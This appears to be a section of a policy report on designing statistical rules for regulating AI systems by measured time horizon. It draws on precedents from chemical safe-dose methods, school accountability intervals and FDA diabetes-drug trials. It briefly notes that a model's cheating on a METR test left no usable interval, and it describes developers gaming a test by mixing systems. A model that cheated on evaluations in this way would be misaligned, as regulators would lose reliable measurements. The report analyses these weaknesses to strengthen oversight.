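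## Evidence from chemicals, schools and diabetes drugs

The incentives described so far are predictions from a model, but regulators in other fields have already had to decide whom uncertainty should count against. For decades, the standard method for setting safe doses of chemicals rewarded small studies. When US states judged schools' test results, they gave the schools the benefit of sampling error. From 2008 to 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended an upper-bound rule for new diabetes drugs. These cases are evidence about incentives only where companies or schools could choose how much to test. Where a regulator fixed the amount, a larger test may show only compliance.

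### Why small animal studies gave higher safe doses

To set a safe level for a chemical in food, regulators usually start from an animal study. Researchers give groups of animals different daily doses and compare each group with an untreated control group. The highest dose at which they detect no harmful effect is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). Regulators then divide the NOAEL by a combined safety factor, commonly 100, to allow for differences between animals and people and among people. A higher NOAEL leads to a higher permitted intake, which benefits the manufacturer.

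However, a study can easily miss a real effect. Suppose that a dose harms 20% of animals and that the harm never occurs in untreated ones. A researcher compares the two groups with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would put so many of the affected animals in the dosed group. The researcher reports an effect if that probability is below 5%. With 10 animals in each group, the probability is 10.5% if three dosed animals are affected and 4.3% if four are. The researcher therefore needs at least four affected animals to report an effect, but the dose will harm only two on average.

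| Animals per group | Affected animals needed | Average number affected | Chance of missing the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 63% |
| 30 | 5 | 6 | 26% |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 2% |

The NOAEL will usually be at least as high as a dose that harms one animal in five when there are 10 animals per group, but will almost always be lower than that dose when there are 50. *Benchmark dose (BMD) modeling* (Haber et al., 2018) calls this a disincentive for larger and better-designed studies. The UK's Committee on Toxicity repeats the point in *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (last updated February 2026).

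The method resembles the lower-bound rule for AI systems, because a dose counts as harmful only if the evidence of harm is strong. Expert judgement limits how far a manufacturer can exploit it. *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017), guidance for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), explains that assessors can reject a NOAEL that the data do not support well. Some assessors also treat a small increase as harmful even if it is not statistically significant. But relying on judgement makes the outcome less predictable. For example, EFSA and an international expert committee reached different decisions about residues of the veterinary drug ractopamine.

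### A replacement that rewards larger studies

Regulators in Europe and the United States now prefer the benchmark dose. Analysts choose a small change in response, such as harm to an extra 10% of animals, and fit a curve to the results from all doses. The benchmark dose is the dose at which the curve reaches that change. Regulators normally base the safe level on the lower confidence bound of the benchmark dose (BMDL). In one of Hardy and colleagues' examples, the benchmark dose for a 5% change is 21.5 and the BMDL is 18.

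The BMDL is a lower bound, but it has the same effect as the upper-bound rule for AI systems. A manufacturer wants a high safe dose and an AI developer seeking clearance wants a low time horizon, so in both cases the regulator uses the end of the confidence interval that is worse for the company. More data narrow the interval and move that end in the company's favour.

Haber and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a study in which group size doesn't change the share of animals affected at each dose. Increasing the groups from 10 animals to 50 lowers the NOAEL from 100 to 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day but raises the BMDL.

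A simple example shows how much a larger study can raise the BMDL. Suppose the share of animals affected at dose x is 1 − exp(−bx), where b measures how toxic the chemical is, and a study finds 20% affected at 100 milligrams and none among the controls. The curve then reaches 10% at about 47 milligrams. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the true share affected at 100 milligrams is 51% with 10 animals per group and 32% with 50. Putting those bounds into the curve gives the BMDLs in the table.

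| Animals per group | NOAEL | BMDL for harm to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 mg or higher | about 15 mg |
| 50 | below 100 mg | about 28 mg |

The larger study nearly doubles the dose from which the regulator starts, whereas under the old method it would have lowered it.

Rewarding precision did not require stricter limits on average. The Committee on Toxicity reports EFSA's conclusion that, with the default choices of response, the BMDL coincides on average with the NOAEL. In principle, a legislature could likewise combine an upper-bound rule for AI systems with a higher time-horizon limit. A typical test would then lead to the same working limit as before, while a more precise test would lead to a higher one.

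Evidence that animal studies grew is hard to find, and there are reasons to doubt that they did. Standard test guidelines strongly influence how researchers design these studies, which limits a manufacturer's freedom to respond to the incentive. According to the Committee on Toxicity, a recent EFSA workshop noted that guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is still designed by default to detect statistically significant effects. Researchers therefore often use few doses, to get the most statistical power from each group. In 2017, Hardy and colleagues "firmly" repeated EFSA's request for a review of the test guidelines. The benchmark dose approach can also give the same information with fewer animals, so the number of animals would be a poor measure of whether the change improved the evidence.

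The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) keeps the old method, the NOAEL, as a fallback for data that no available model describes adequately. A manufacturer could therefore benefit from data too poor to model, unless the regulator asked for a better study. A time-horizon law would have a similar weakness if the regulator used the point estimate whenever a test produced no usable interval. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no usable interval when METR counted the model's cheating as success.

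The chemical case is therefore good evidence that a rule can reward weak tests and that regulators can remove the reward, but it is weak evidence about how companies respond. AI developers might respond more strongly, because no established guideline fixes the number of tasks, or less strongly, because new eight-hour tasks are harder to obtain than extra laboratory animals.

### Confidence intervals for school results

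The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required US states to set targets for the share of pupils proficient in reading and mathematics. A school had to meet the targets overall and for each sufficiently large group of pupils, such as those with disabilities or from low-income families. Schools that received certain federal funds faced increasingly serious consequences if they kept missing the targets.

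Many states added a confidence interval, often at the 95% or 99% level, to allow for chance variation in small groups. A group could then pass with a result below the target if the shortfall was within the margin of error. This was equivalent to the lower-bound rule, because the state had to show that a group had missed the target.

In this invented example, the target is 60% and half the pupils in a group would be proficient in a typical year. The next table uses a one-sided 95% bound, with each year's pupils treated as a random sample.

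| Pupils in the group | Lowest passing result with the interval | Chance of passing without the interval | Chance of passing with the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 pupils (47%) | 18% | 71% |
| 300 | 167 pupils (56%) | 0.03% | 3% |

Both groups are equally far below the target, but with the interval, the smaller one usually passes and the larger one almost always fails. These are calculated chances, not measured pass rates. States also chose their own tests, targets and minimum group sizes, so comparing pass rates between two states would not isolate the effect of the interval.

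States had a reasonable argument for the interval. If a school had five groups exactly at the target and their results were independent, its chance of missing at least one target would be about 97% without the interval and 23% with it. In practice the results aren't independent, because one pupil can belong to several groups. A developer would have the same problem if a law set separate time-horizon limits for several kinds of work and required the developer's system to meet all of them.

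The school case shows who benefits from uncertainty, but not how much testing they would choose to do. A school could not enrol hundreds of extra pupils to narrow its interval, and the law required it to test at least 95% of the pupils in each group that counted. This also stopped schools from improving their results by keeping many weaker pupils out of the test. An AI developer has much more control over the size of a test, so a lower-bound rule would need a similar restriction on leaving out tasks.

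### The FDA's upper-bound rule for diabetes drugs

The diabetes rule is the closest of these precedents to an upper-bound rule for AI systems. Cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death among people with type 2 diabetes. In 2007 an analysis of 42 trials suggested that the widely used diabetes drug rosiglitazone raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. The FDA had been approving diabetes drugs mainly on evidence that they lowered blood sugar, often from trials with few high-risk patients.

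In December 2008 the agency issued guidance on cardiovascular risk, which it reprinted in a background document for an advisory panel (FDA, 2018). The guidance uses the risk ratio, which compares how often cardiovascular events occur with the new drug and with the comparison treatment. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 1.3 means that the new drug raises the risk by 30%. What the company had to do depended on the upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval:

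- **1.8 or above:** the company should run a large safety trial before applying for approval.
- **Between 1.3 and 1.8:** the FDA could approve the drug, but the company would generally have to run another trial afterwards to show that the upper bound was below 1.3.
- **Below 1.3:** the company would generally not need a further trial.

The guidance was formally a recommendation, but companies had good reason to follow it. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy* reported that the FDA had indicated it might not approve Takeda's drug alogliptin because the data on cardiovascular risk were insufficient. Takeda had applied before the agency finalised the guidance.

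The FDA also considered the estimate itself, warning in its guidance that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8. Under a rule that used only the upper bound, a drug could pass despite strong evidence of harm. After about 460 events, a drug with an estimated ratio of 1.5 would have an upper bound just below 1.8 and a lower bound of about 1.25. A time-horizon limit needs this safeguard less if the law treats every system below the limit as acceptable. The safeguard would matter if the regulator set a deliberately loose limit for provisional clearance, as the FDA did with 1.8.

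### Why the trials needed 122 or 611 events

The precision of these trials depends mainly on the number of cardiovascular events, not the number of patients. If equal numbers of patients receive each treatment and E events occur in total, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the risk ratio is approximately

s = 2/√E

Let r be the true ratio and L the limit, either 1.8 or 1.3. The formula for the upper-bound rule then gives the chance of meeting the limit as

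F(ln(L/r)/s − 1.96)

The distance to the limit is now in natural logarithms instead of doublings, and z is 1.96 because the FDA used the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. For a 90% chance, the expression in brackets has to be 1.28. Solving for E gives

E = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)²/(ln(L/r))² ≈ 42/(ln(L/r))²

If the drug has no effect on cardiovascular risk, r is 1, and the company needs 122 events for the 1.8 limit and 611 for the 1.3 limit. *Impact of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration Cardiovascular Assessment Requirements* (Hirshberg and Raz, 2011) gave similar ranges of 100 to 140 and about 600 to 700 events.

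| True risk ratio | Events for a 90% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit | Events for a 90% chance of meeting the 1.3 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 88 | 311 |
| 1.0 | 122 | 611 |
| 1.1 | 174 | about 1,510 |
| 1.2 | 256 | about 6,560 |

As with time horizons, the amount of testing needed rises steeply near the limit. A drug that raises risk by 20% is within the 1.3 limit, but showing this would take more than ten times as many events as it would for a harmless drug. The rule worked best for drugs whose true ratio was close to or below 1. AI systems may more often be close to a time-horizon limit, because their capabilities have been rising towards and past any fixed number of hours.

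### How companies responded

SUSTAIN-6, a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide, closely matches the calculation. The company ran it to meet the 1.8 limit before approval. The trial enrolled 3,297 patients and was to continue until at least 122 events had occurred and the last patient had been in the trial for two years. The company therefore planned for the number of events that gives a harmless drug a 90% chance of meeting the limit.

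SAVOR-TIMI, a much larger trial with 16,492 patients, tested saxagliptin after its approval in July 2009. The FDA's background document compares the trial's events with those in the original application, and does the same for liraglutide and alogliptin. The ranges in the next table assume equal groups and an estimated ratio of exactly 1, so they show the precision each number of events could provide, not the trials' actual results.

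| Drug | Events in the original application | Events in the later trial | 95% range with the original events | 95% range with the later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1,222 | 0.54 to 1.86 | 0.89 to 1.12 |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1,302 | 0.53 to 1.89 | 0.90 to 1.11 |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 621 | 0.40 to 2.52 | 0.85 to 1.17 |

A harmless drug would have about a 46% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit with 40 events, and about a 24% chance with 18. This may help explain why alogliptin had more difficulty than the other two. All three applications relied on trials companies had designed before the guidance, when extra cardiovascular events had little regulatory value.

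The table is strong evidence that the rule made measurements more precise, but not all of the increase in precision came from an incentive. The FDA required the trial of saxagliptin after approval, so the company could not reject the extra precision as too costly. SUSTAIN-6 is closer to the AI model, because its sponsor needed the result to sell the drug and could choose how large a margin of safety to build into the trial.

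Some companies also had a reason to exceed the requirement. SAVOR-TIMI collected 1,222 events, twice the 611 that a harmless drug needs to meet the 1.3 limit. According to Hirshberg and Raz, its sponsor also wanted to find out whether saxagliptin reduced cardiovascular risk. That many events gave the trial about a 90% chance of demonstrating a benefit if the true reduction was 17%. Such a result could be commercially valuable. Mezher (2020) reports in *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs* that the FDA later approved empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death in people with type 2 diabetes. AI developers have no obvious equivalent reason to exceed the requirements of a time-horizon test, because showing that a system is well below the limit also shows customers that it is less capable.

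Companies also changed which patients they recruited. In saxagliptin's main pre-approval trials, only 3% to 13% of patients had a history of coronary artery disease, while nearly 80% of patients in SAVOR-TIMI had established cardiovascular disease. The earlier programme had about 40 events among more than 5,000 participants, or 0.8%, while 7.4% of SAVOR-TIMI patients had events, partly because they were followed for longer. At the lower rate, a company would need about 76,000 patients to reach 611 events, and at the higher rate about 8,200. The guidance asked for high-risk patients, but companies also had a financial reason to recruit them. Under an upper-bound rule, an AI developer would similarly want tasks near the limit, where the result is uncertain, because very easy tasks provide little evidence about an 8-hour threshold.

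The FDA limited some of the ways a company could influence the count. It asked for an independent committee to review each suspected event without knowing which treatment the patient had received. It also asked companies to submit their statistical methods in a protocol. Reviewers of AI tests could likewise judge suspected cheating without knowing how each decision would affect clearance.

### Before-and-after comparisons and cost

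The most quoted estimate of the rule's effect on programme size comes from Viereck and Boudes. They compared four drugs that act on incretins, hormones that help to control blood sugar, with other diabetes drugs that the FDA had approved or delayed. Policy & Medicine's *FDA Regulations Doubles Review Time and Quadruples Trial Size for Diabetes Therapies* (2011) summarises the results. After the guidance, applications included more than 2.5 times as many patients and more than four times as many patient-years (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year), and review time more than doubled.

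These ratios probably overstate how much the rule enlarged the trials. Hirshberg and Raz note that the development programmes for two of the four incretin drugs, saxagliptin and liraglutide, had finished before the FDA issued its guidance. The rule could have lengthened the FDA's review of those drugs, but it could not have enlarged trials that were already over.

Diabetes trials were already becoming more demanding before 2008. *Changes in the Characteristics of New Drug Applications* (Lin 2007) examined 15 diabetes drugs that the FDA had approved since the early 1990s. Nine of 25 indicators of trial complexity trended upward, mostly among oral drugs. Testing would therefore probably have grown somewhat without the rule. The comparison of cardiovascular events is more convincing evidence of the rule's effect, because the number of events rose more than 30-fold for each of the three drugs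 and the later trials directly addressed the FDA's requirement.

Accounts of the earlier requirements also differ. Hirshberg and Raz report that, in its previous guidelines, the FDA asked for at least 2,500 patients exposed to a new diabetes drug, including 1,300 to 1,500 for a year or more. Granger and Sharma (2020), in *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies*, give much lower figures of 300 to 600 patients for six months and 100 for a year. Any estimate of how much the 2008 guidance raised the minimum therefore depends heavily on which account is used.

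Europe is also an imperfect comparison. The European Medicines Agency's 2012 guideline set no fixed limits for the risk ratio, according to *Clinical Development Approaches and Statistical Methodologies to Prospectively Assess the Cardiovascular Risk* (2015). But a company that wanted to sell a drug in both markets could use the same trial for both regulators, so the American rule could also have increased the evidence available in Europe.

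The trials were clearly expensive, but reliable totals are scarce. *Evaluating the cardiovascular safety of new medications for type 2 diabetes* counted 17 completed or ongoing trials with more than 140,000 participants, an average of over 8,000 each. Granger and Sharma mention an estimate of $2 billion in connection with the trials, but describe it as the cost "from discovery to FDA approval". It therefore seems to cover a drug's entire development and is not a usable estimate of the rule's cost.

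It is also unclear how many drugs the cost kept off the market. Between the guidance and the 2018 panel meeting, the FDA approved 13 new non-insulin products for type 2 diabetes, not counting fixed combinations. Development evidently continued, but this does not show how many products companies would have submitted if the rule had cost them less. As in Tetenov's model, companies that the rule deterred would not have applied, so the regulator could not count them.

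### What the trials found

By October 2018, eight drugs had completed trials under the guidance. No trial showed an increase in the combined risk of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke, or in the similar combination that some trials used, and some showed a reduction. These results provided reassurance about widely used drugs but also raised the question of whether every new drug needed such a large trial.

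Eight favourable results do not show that the rule was unnecessary. Even if the eight drugs had been a random sample of all diabetes drugs, the results would be compatible with up to 31% of such drugs being harmful (one-sided 95% bound), assuming that the trials would have detected the harm. But all eight were approved products, and companies may have abandoned riskier drugs earlier, in some cases because they expected them to fail the test.

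The trials also found harms that the FDA's limit did not cover. Canagliflozin nearly doubled the risk of amputation in its trials. Granger and Sharma report that saxagliptin raised the risk of heart failure by 27%, with an interval from 7% to 51%. In the smaller trial of alogliptin, the estimated increase was 19%, but the interval ran from a 10% reduction to a 58% increase. The difference between the two heart-failure results could easily be due to chance. A regulator that treated alogliptin as safe because its result was not statistically significant would repeat the mistake behind the NOAEL.

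These discoveries are a benefit of large tests that the developer's calculation leaves out. A company pays for a trial with enough events to meet the limit, but patients and doctors also gain from what the trial reveals about other risks. A large AI test might also reveal unsafe behaviour or flaws in the tasks, but repeated runs of a narrow set of software tasks would be less likely to uncover new problems than a trial that follows thousands of patients for years.

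### Why the FDA dropped the limit

In October 2018, the advisory panel voted 10 to 9 to keep requiring companies to rule out an unacceptable increase in cardiovascular risk for every new diabetes drug. AJMC's *After FDA panel vote some see next generation of cardiovascular safety trials* reported that members on both sides wanted changes to the guidance. The panel also discussed whether to limit trials after approval to drugs that showed signs of risk during development.

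In March 2020, the agency withdrew the 2008 guidance and published a draft replacement, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). The draft has no general limit for the upper confidence bound. It instead recommends minimum amounts of evidence before approval, including:

- at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug in the final stage of trials
- at least 1,500 patients exposed for a year or more, and 500 for two years or more
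- at least 1,200 patients who are over 65 or have chronic kidney disease or established cardiovascular disease.

The FDA can still ask for a minimum number of events when it has a particular concern. Industry groups objected even to the new minimum of 4,000 patient-years. Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Drugs* summarised their comments as saying that it was unnecessarily large and lacked justification.

The new minimum guarantees exposure, but not a precise estimate of cardiovascular risk. Saxagliptin's pre-approval programme had about 40 events in 5,051 patient-years. At that rate, 4,000 patient-years on a new drug and another 4,000 on a comparison treatment would produce about 63 events. A harmless drug would then have about a 65% chance of meeting the old 1.8 limit and an 18% chance of meeting the 1.3 limit. The draft also calls for more high-risk patients, so the number of events would probably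 be higher.

The FDA could relax its requirement partly because the completed trials covered three classes of drug and had repeatedly found no excess risk. An AI regulator would have less reason to relax a time-horizon limit after a series of clearances, because new systems are usually more capable than the ones they replace. It would also have less time to learn from tests after release. Patients in SAVOR-TIMI had a median follow-up of 2.1 years, and an AI developer might replace a system several times in that time.

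## Which rule yields better evidence, and what could replace all three

Test results are more useful to a regulator if they are precise, if few systems get the wrong verdict once developers have chosen their tests, and if little of the testing is wasted. Testing is wasted if a smaller test would have led to the same verdict almost as reliably. These aims can conflict. For example, a rule can make developers measure permitted systems very precisely while the regulator learns almost nothing about the systems it wants to catch.

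### Errors after developers have chosen their tests

The next table compares a 4-hour system and a 16-hour system under the hypothetical 8-hour limit. Each developer knows its system's true horizon and values clearance at the cost of 20,000 tasks. The developer of the 4-hour system chooses the test that maximises its expected gain, and the developer of the 16-hour system chooses the smallest test allowed.

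| Rule | Minimum test | Tasks, 4-hour system | Tasks, 16-hour system | False classification | False clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-bound | 20 tasks | 860 | 20 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Point-estimate | 20 tasks | 350 | 20 | 0.5% | 27% |
| Lower-bound | 20 tasks | 80 | 20 | 0.2% | 85% |
| Point-estimate | 200 tasks | 350 | 200 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

False classification is below 1% in every row because the developer of the 4-hour system keeps buying tasks until the system is almost certain to pass. The rules differ much more in false clearance. With a 20-task minimum, the upper-bound rule is the only one that rarely clears the 16-hour system.

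The low rates of false classification depend on having many suitable tasks. If only 200 existed, about as many as in METR's January 2026 set, the regulator would classify the 4-hour system 38% of the time under the upper-bound rule and 2.5% under the point-estimate rule.

None of the rules gives the regulator a precise measurement of the 16-hour system if the minimum is 20 tasks. The standard error is then about 1.6 doublings, so a typical 95% interval would run from about 2 to 140 hours. With 200 tasks, it would run from 8 to 32 hours. The regulator might need that precision even after classifying the system, for instance to decide how strict the duties for that system should be.

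### A point-estimate rule with a larger minimum test

The point-estimate rule with a 200-task minimum, shown in the last row of the table, is the strongest alternative to the upper-bound rule. It falsely clears the 16-hour system about 2.5% of the time, and the two developers buy about 550 tasks in total, compared with about 880 under the upper-bound rule. Raising the minimum to about 260 tasks would deter the developer of the 16-hour system from testing at all.

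The comparison changes for systems closer to the limit. The next table shows the chance of clearance for systems that are truly over it.

| True horizon | Distance over the limit, in doublings | Upper-bound rule, 20-task minimum | Point-estimate rule, 200-task minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 h 31 min | 0.25 | 4% | 31% |
| 11 h 19 min | 0.5 | 2.5% | 16% |
| 16 h | 1 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 22 h 38 min | 1.5 | 0.5% | developer does not test |

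Requiring a larger minimum test works well for catching systems far over the limit but poorly for those just over it. The point-estimate rule would need a minimum of about 2,700 tasks, nearly 12 times as many as METR had, to reduce the 31% chance to about 4%. The upper-bound rule keeps that chance below 5% with any number of tasks, as long as the reported standard error is right.

The upper-bound rule's protection raises the risk of false classification for systems just under the limit. Under that rule, a system at 6 hours 44 minutes has a 14% risk after about 6,100 tasks, compared with 6% after about 1,900 tasks under the point-estimate rule.

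The upper-bound rule is therefore better if even a small excess over the limit is dangerous, if many systems are likely to be just over it, and if there are enough long tasks to show that systems under the limit are in fact under it. The point-estimate rule with a larger minimum is better if tasks are scarce, or if risk rises gradually and 8 hours is just a round number. If risk rises gradually, a system at 9.5 hours is not much more dangerous than one at 8, so clearing it by mistake does little harm.

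The mix of systems also affects the amount of testing. If nine in ten systems have true horizons of 16 hours and the rest have 4 hours, developers run an average of about 100 tasks per system under the upper-bound rule and about 215 under the point-estimate rule with a 200-task minimum. The upper-bound average is lower because most developers run only 20 tasks. About 10% of the systems cleared under the upper-bound rule are over the limit, compared with 18% under the point-estimate rule.

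A legislature could also combine the upper-bound rule with a 200-task minimum. The chance of clearance would then fall to 1.6% for the system at 9 hours 31 minutes and to only about 0.02% for the 16-hour system. A 0.02% chance is worth the cost of about 4 tasks, not 200, so the developer of the 16-hour system would not take the test, and the regulator would receive no measurement of that system. The developer of the 4-hour system would still buy about 860 tasks.

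### How to set the minimum

A flat minimum wastes tests on systems far below the limit. The developer of a system with a 30-minute horizon would choose about 40 tasks under the point-estimate rule and about 80 under the upper-bound rule. A 200-task minimum would force it to run at least 120 more, which would cost $600,000 or more at $5,000 per task. The regulator could avoid most of this waste by letting a developer stop early when the evidence is already overwhelming.

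The regulator could instead set a maximum standard error. This would give a developer no credit for nearly identical tasks or correlated repeat runs, if the tester calculated the standard error properly. But this limit would be harder to meet for capable systems, because they fail few of the available tasks. Of the four METR intervals compared at the start, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was narrow enough to meet a maximum of 0.51 doublings. The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were slightly too wide, and Claude Opus 4.6 would have needed about three times as much information.

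Neither kind of minimum removes errors that all the tasks share, so a large test could meet the requirement and still give the wrong answer.

### Rewards that depend on the strength of evidence

All three rules give the developer either full clearance or none, and a fixed standard of proof stops deterring bad products once approval is valuable enough. In an example from *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, approval is worth 100 times the cost of a trial, and the trial passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If developers test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs are ineffective.

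The paper's solution is to cap a company's earnings according to an e-value, a non-negative number calculated from the test results whose average is at most 1 if the product is bad. A high e-value is therefore evidence that the product is good. If the licence allows the company to earn at most the cost of the test multiplied by the e-value, a company with a bad product can't expect to make a profit. Conversely, any scheme that makes bad products unprofitable must consist of licences of this form.

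For the 8-hour limit, a bad product is a system at or over 8 hours. One suitable e-value compares how likely a 4-hour system and an 8-hour system would each be to produce the result. The next table assumes that each task costs $5,000 and full clearance is worth $100 million.

| Tasks | Cost of test | Estimated horizon | E-value | Maximum earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $1 million | 5 h 39 min | 1 | $1 million |
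| 200 | $1 million | 4 h | 6.9 | $6.9 million |
| 200 | $1 million | 2 h 50 min | 47 | $47 million |
| 800 | $4 million | 4 h | about 2,200 | $100 million (full clearance) |

Under the e-value scheme, the regulator needs to know the cost of the test and how its results vary, but not how many bad products there are or what clearance is worth to each developer. The regulator can let each developer propose its own licence and check only that the average payout for a bad product doesn't exceed the cost of the test. A developer that knows its system is good would choose an all-or-nothing licence, with the significance level Tetenov recommends. A developer could loosen Tetenov's rule by understating its stake, but under the e-value scheme this would limit its own earnings.

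Like Tetenov's rule, such schemes have the best worst-case result for a regulator that knows nothing about the mix of products. However, the regulator has to enforce partial licences, which for an AI system might mean capping revenue or the number of users. A system with few users could still do serious damage, and a developer might benefit in ways a revenue cap doesn't cover, such as by using the system in its own research.

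Chugg and colleagues extend the scheme to rewards that a company receives while testing continues. The regulator attaches a reward to each of several milestones for the strength of evidence. A bad product has a probability of at most 1/a of ever reaching evidence level a, so a reward of r at that level earns it at most r/a on average. The regulator keeps bad products unprofitable by setting the rewards so that these amounts add up to no more than the entry cost.

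Suppose entry costs $1 million. The regulator could allow $1 million of earnings at an evidence level of 4, another $5 million at 20 and another $50 million at 100. A bad product would then earn, on average, at most $250,000, $250,000 and $500,000 from these three allowances, which add up to the entry cost. An AI developer could start selling to a few customers early and expand as the evidence grew. However, the guarantee allows the company to keep its rewards even if later results are worse, and a regulator concerned about safety would probably want to be able to withdraw permission.

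### When a developer can combine systems

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, apply the same approach to companies that provide AI models. The regulator sees only how a model behaves on tests. It offers licences meant to attract every compliant provider and make entry unprofitable for every non-compliant one. The paper proves that such a set of licences exists only if the requirement meets certain mathematical conditions. The main one is that a random mixture of two non-compliant models must also count as non-compliant. Otherwise a provider could pass by switching at random between two non-compliant models.

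In one of the paper's experiments, models had to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. Nearly all the water birds in the training data appeared against water, so an ordinary model often relied on the background. The compliant model was trained to avoid this. Entry cost 15 units, and the licence could grow to at most 250. As evidence accumulated, the compliant model's licence reached the maximum, while the ordinary model's never recovered the entry fee.

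The paper does not discuss time horizons, but its condition reveals a weakness in measuring them with a fitted curve. Suppose a test has equal numbers of 1-hour, 4-hour and 16-hour tasks, and a developer has two systems that each have a 9-hour horizon. One system's success rate falls slowly, from 65% on 1-hour tasks to 46% on 16-hour tasks. The other system's rate falls steeply, from almost 100% to 8%. If the developer chooses between them at random for each run, a logistic curve fitted to the combined results gives a horizon of about 7.6 hours. Under the point-estimate rule with an 8-hour limit, a large test would probably place the combination below the limit even though both systems exceed it.

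This happens because most of the tasks are shorter than the limit. Adding an equal number of 64-hour tasks would balance the set around 8 hours and remove the effect. The regulator could also directly limit the average success rate on 8-hour tasks, because the average of two rates above 50% is also above 50%.

Separate limits for several kinds of work would create a similar problem. A developer with one system over the limit for software and another over the limit for research might alternate between them and get average results below both limits. The regulator could instead use a weighted average across kinds of work, or prohibit such mixtures as well, but prohibiting them would exclude some compliant systems.

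### Tests with different standards and prices

A regulator could also offer a choice of tests and charge a higher fee for a looser standard. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) shows how such a menu can reveal what companies privately believe about their products. A looser standard raises a good product's chance of passing more than it raises a bad product's, so a confident company is willing to pay more for it.

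Suppose every developer takes a 200-task test and can choose between a 5% and a 10% significance level. The looser level raises the chance of clearance from 63% to 75% for the 4-hour system and from 5% to 10% for a system exactly at 8 hours. If clearance is worth $100 million, the looser level is worth about $12.7 million to the 4-hour system's developer and $5 million to the 8-hour system's. If choosing the looser level carried a $9 million surcharge, a developer unsure whether its system's horizon was 4 or 8 hours would choose it only if it thought the probability of 8 hours was below about 48%.

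In the example, this works only up to a significance level of about 16%. Anything looser would help the 8-hour system more than the 4-hour one, so the regulator could not offer it even to the most confident developers. The paper finds the same limit for a test of almost the same strength, assuming that the market, not the regulator, sets the value of approval.

The regulator has to know how likely good products are to pass at each level. For a horizon test, that depends on how the results vary between tasks and how far below the limit good systems usually are. The fixed-reward version of the scheme also assumes that approval is worth the same to every company, but AI developers' stakes differ greatly. If clearance were worth $500 million, the looser level would be worth $25 million even to a developer that knew its system was exactly at the limit. The developers with the most to gain would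 then pay the $9 million surcharge, whether or not they were confident in their systems.

### A minimum for expected welfare

*Designing persuasive experiments* (Adusumilli and Vemulapati, 2026) proposes that the regulator judge a test by how much it is expected to improve decisions. The regulator and the company start with a shared prior, a set of probabilities for how good the product might be. The company proposes a test design, including when testing will stop. The regulator accepts any design whose expected benefit to society reaches a stated minimum. After the test, it approves the product if the evidence shows a benefit on balance.

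Without the minimum, the company would stop as soon as the estimated benefit was barely positive, because that would be enough for approval. One natural minimum is the expected benefit of a conventional trial. The company can then look for a cheaper design that is just as useful to the regulator. In the paper's numerical study, based on historical clinical trials, this approach reduced the expected number of patients by more than 48% and saved companies nearly $6 million. The design divides patients between treatments as a classical design does, so the saving probably comes mainly from better stopping rules.

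The saving is similar in the time-horizon example. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a horizon of 4 or 16 hours. A fixed test of 200 tasks under the point-estimate rule has a 2.5% risk of error in each direction. A test that stops once one horizon is 39 times as likely as the other has about the same risks but needs about 90 tasks on average.

The regulator needs a credible prior and a way to value the harm from false clearance, but it doesn't need to know the company's costs or preferences, which the company could misrepresent. Drug regulators can base a prior on many earlier trials of similar products, but AI developers have released few systems near any given limit. New systems are also usually more capable than earlier ones, so a prior based on past results would tend to be too favourable to the developer.

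### Duties that increase with the time horizon

With a single limit, a small measurement error can decide whether a developer faces all of the duties or none. A legislature could avoid this by phasing in the duties as the measured horizon increases. Suppose the duties that now start at 8 hours instead increased evenly over four doublings, from 2 hours to 32 hours. If the full duties cost as much as running 20,000 tasks, each doubling would add the cost of 5,000 tasks. An error of a quarter of a doubling would then change the developer's cost by the equivalent of 1,250 tasks, instead of possibly all 20,000.

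If duties depend on the best estimate of a system's horizon, developers have almost no reason to test beyond the minimum. Errors above and below the true horizon cancel out on average, so a noisy test leads to the same expected duties as a precise one, except near the ends of the scale.

Basing the duties on the upper confidence bound restores the incentive, because every developer pays for its own uncertainty. If k is the cost of the duties added by each doubling and c the cost of a task, the best test size is

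n = (kzσ/2c)^(2/3)

In this example, the developers of the 4-hour and 16-hour systems both choose a test of about 960 tasks, because the formula does not include the true horizon. Under a single limit, the 16-hour system's developer has no reason to test beyond the minimum. The regulator gets precise measurements on both sides of 8 hours, but the two developers together run about 1,920 tasks, more than twice as many as under the upper-bound rule with a single limit.

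The upper bound also makes each developer's duties heavier than its true horizon warrants, by the equivalent of about 1,900 tasks. The legislature could offset this by starting the scale at a longer horizon. It would also need to know how risk increases with the horizon and which duties it can divide into steps. Reporting can become gradually more detailed, but protection against model theft is harder to divide.

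### Being stricter than the evidence warrants

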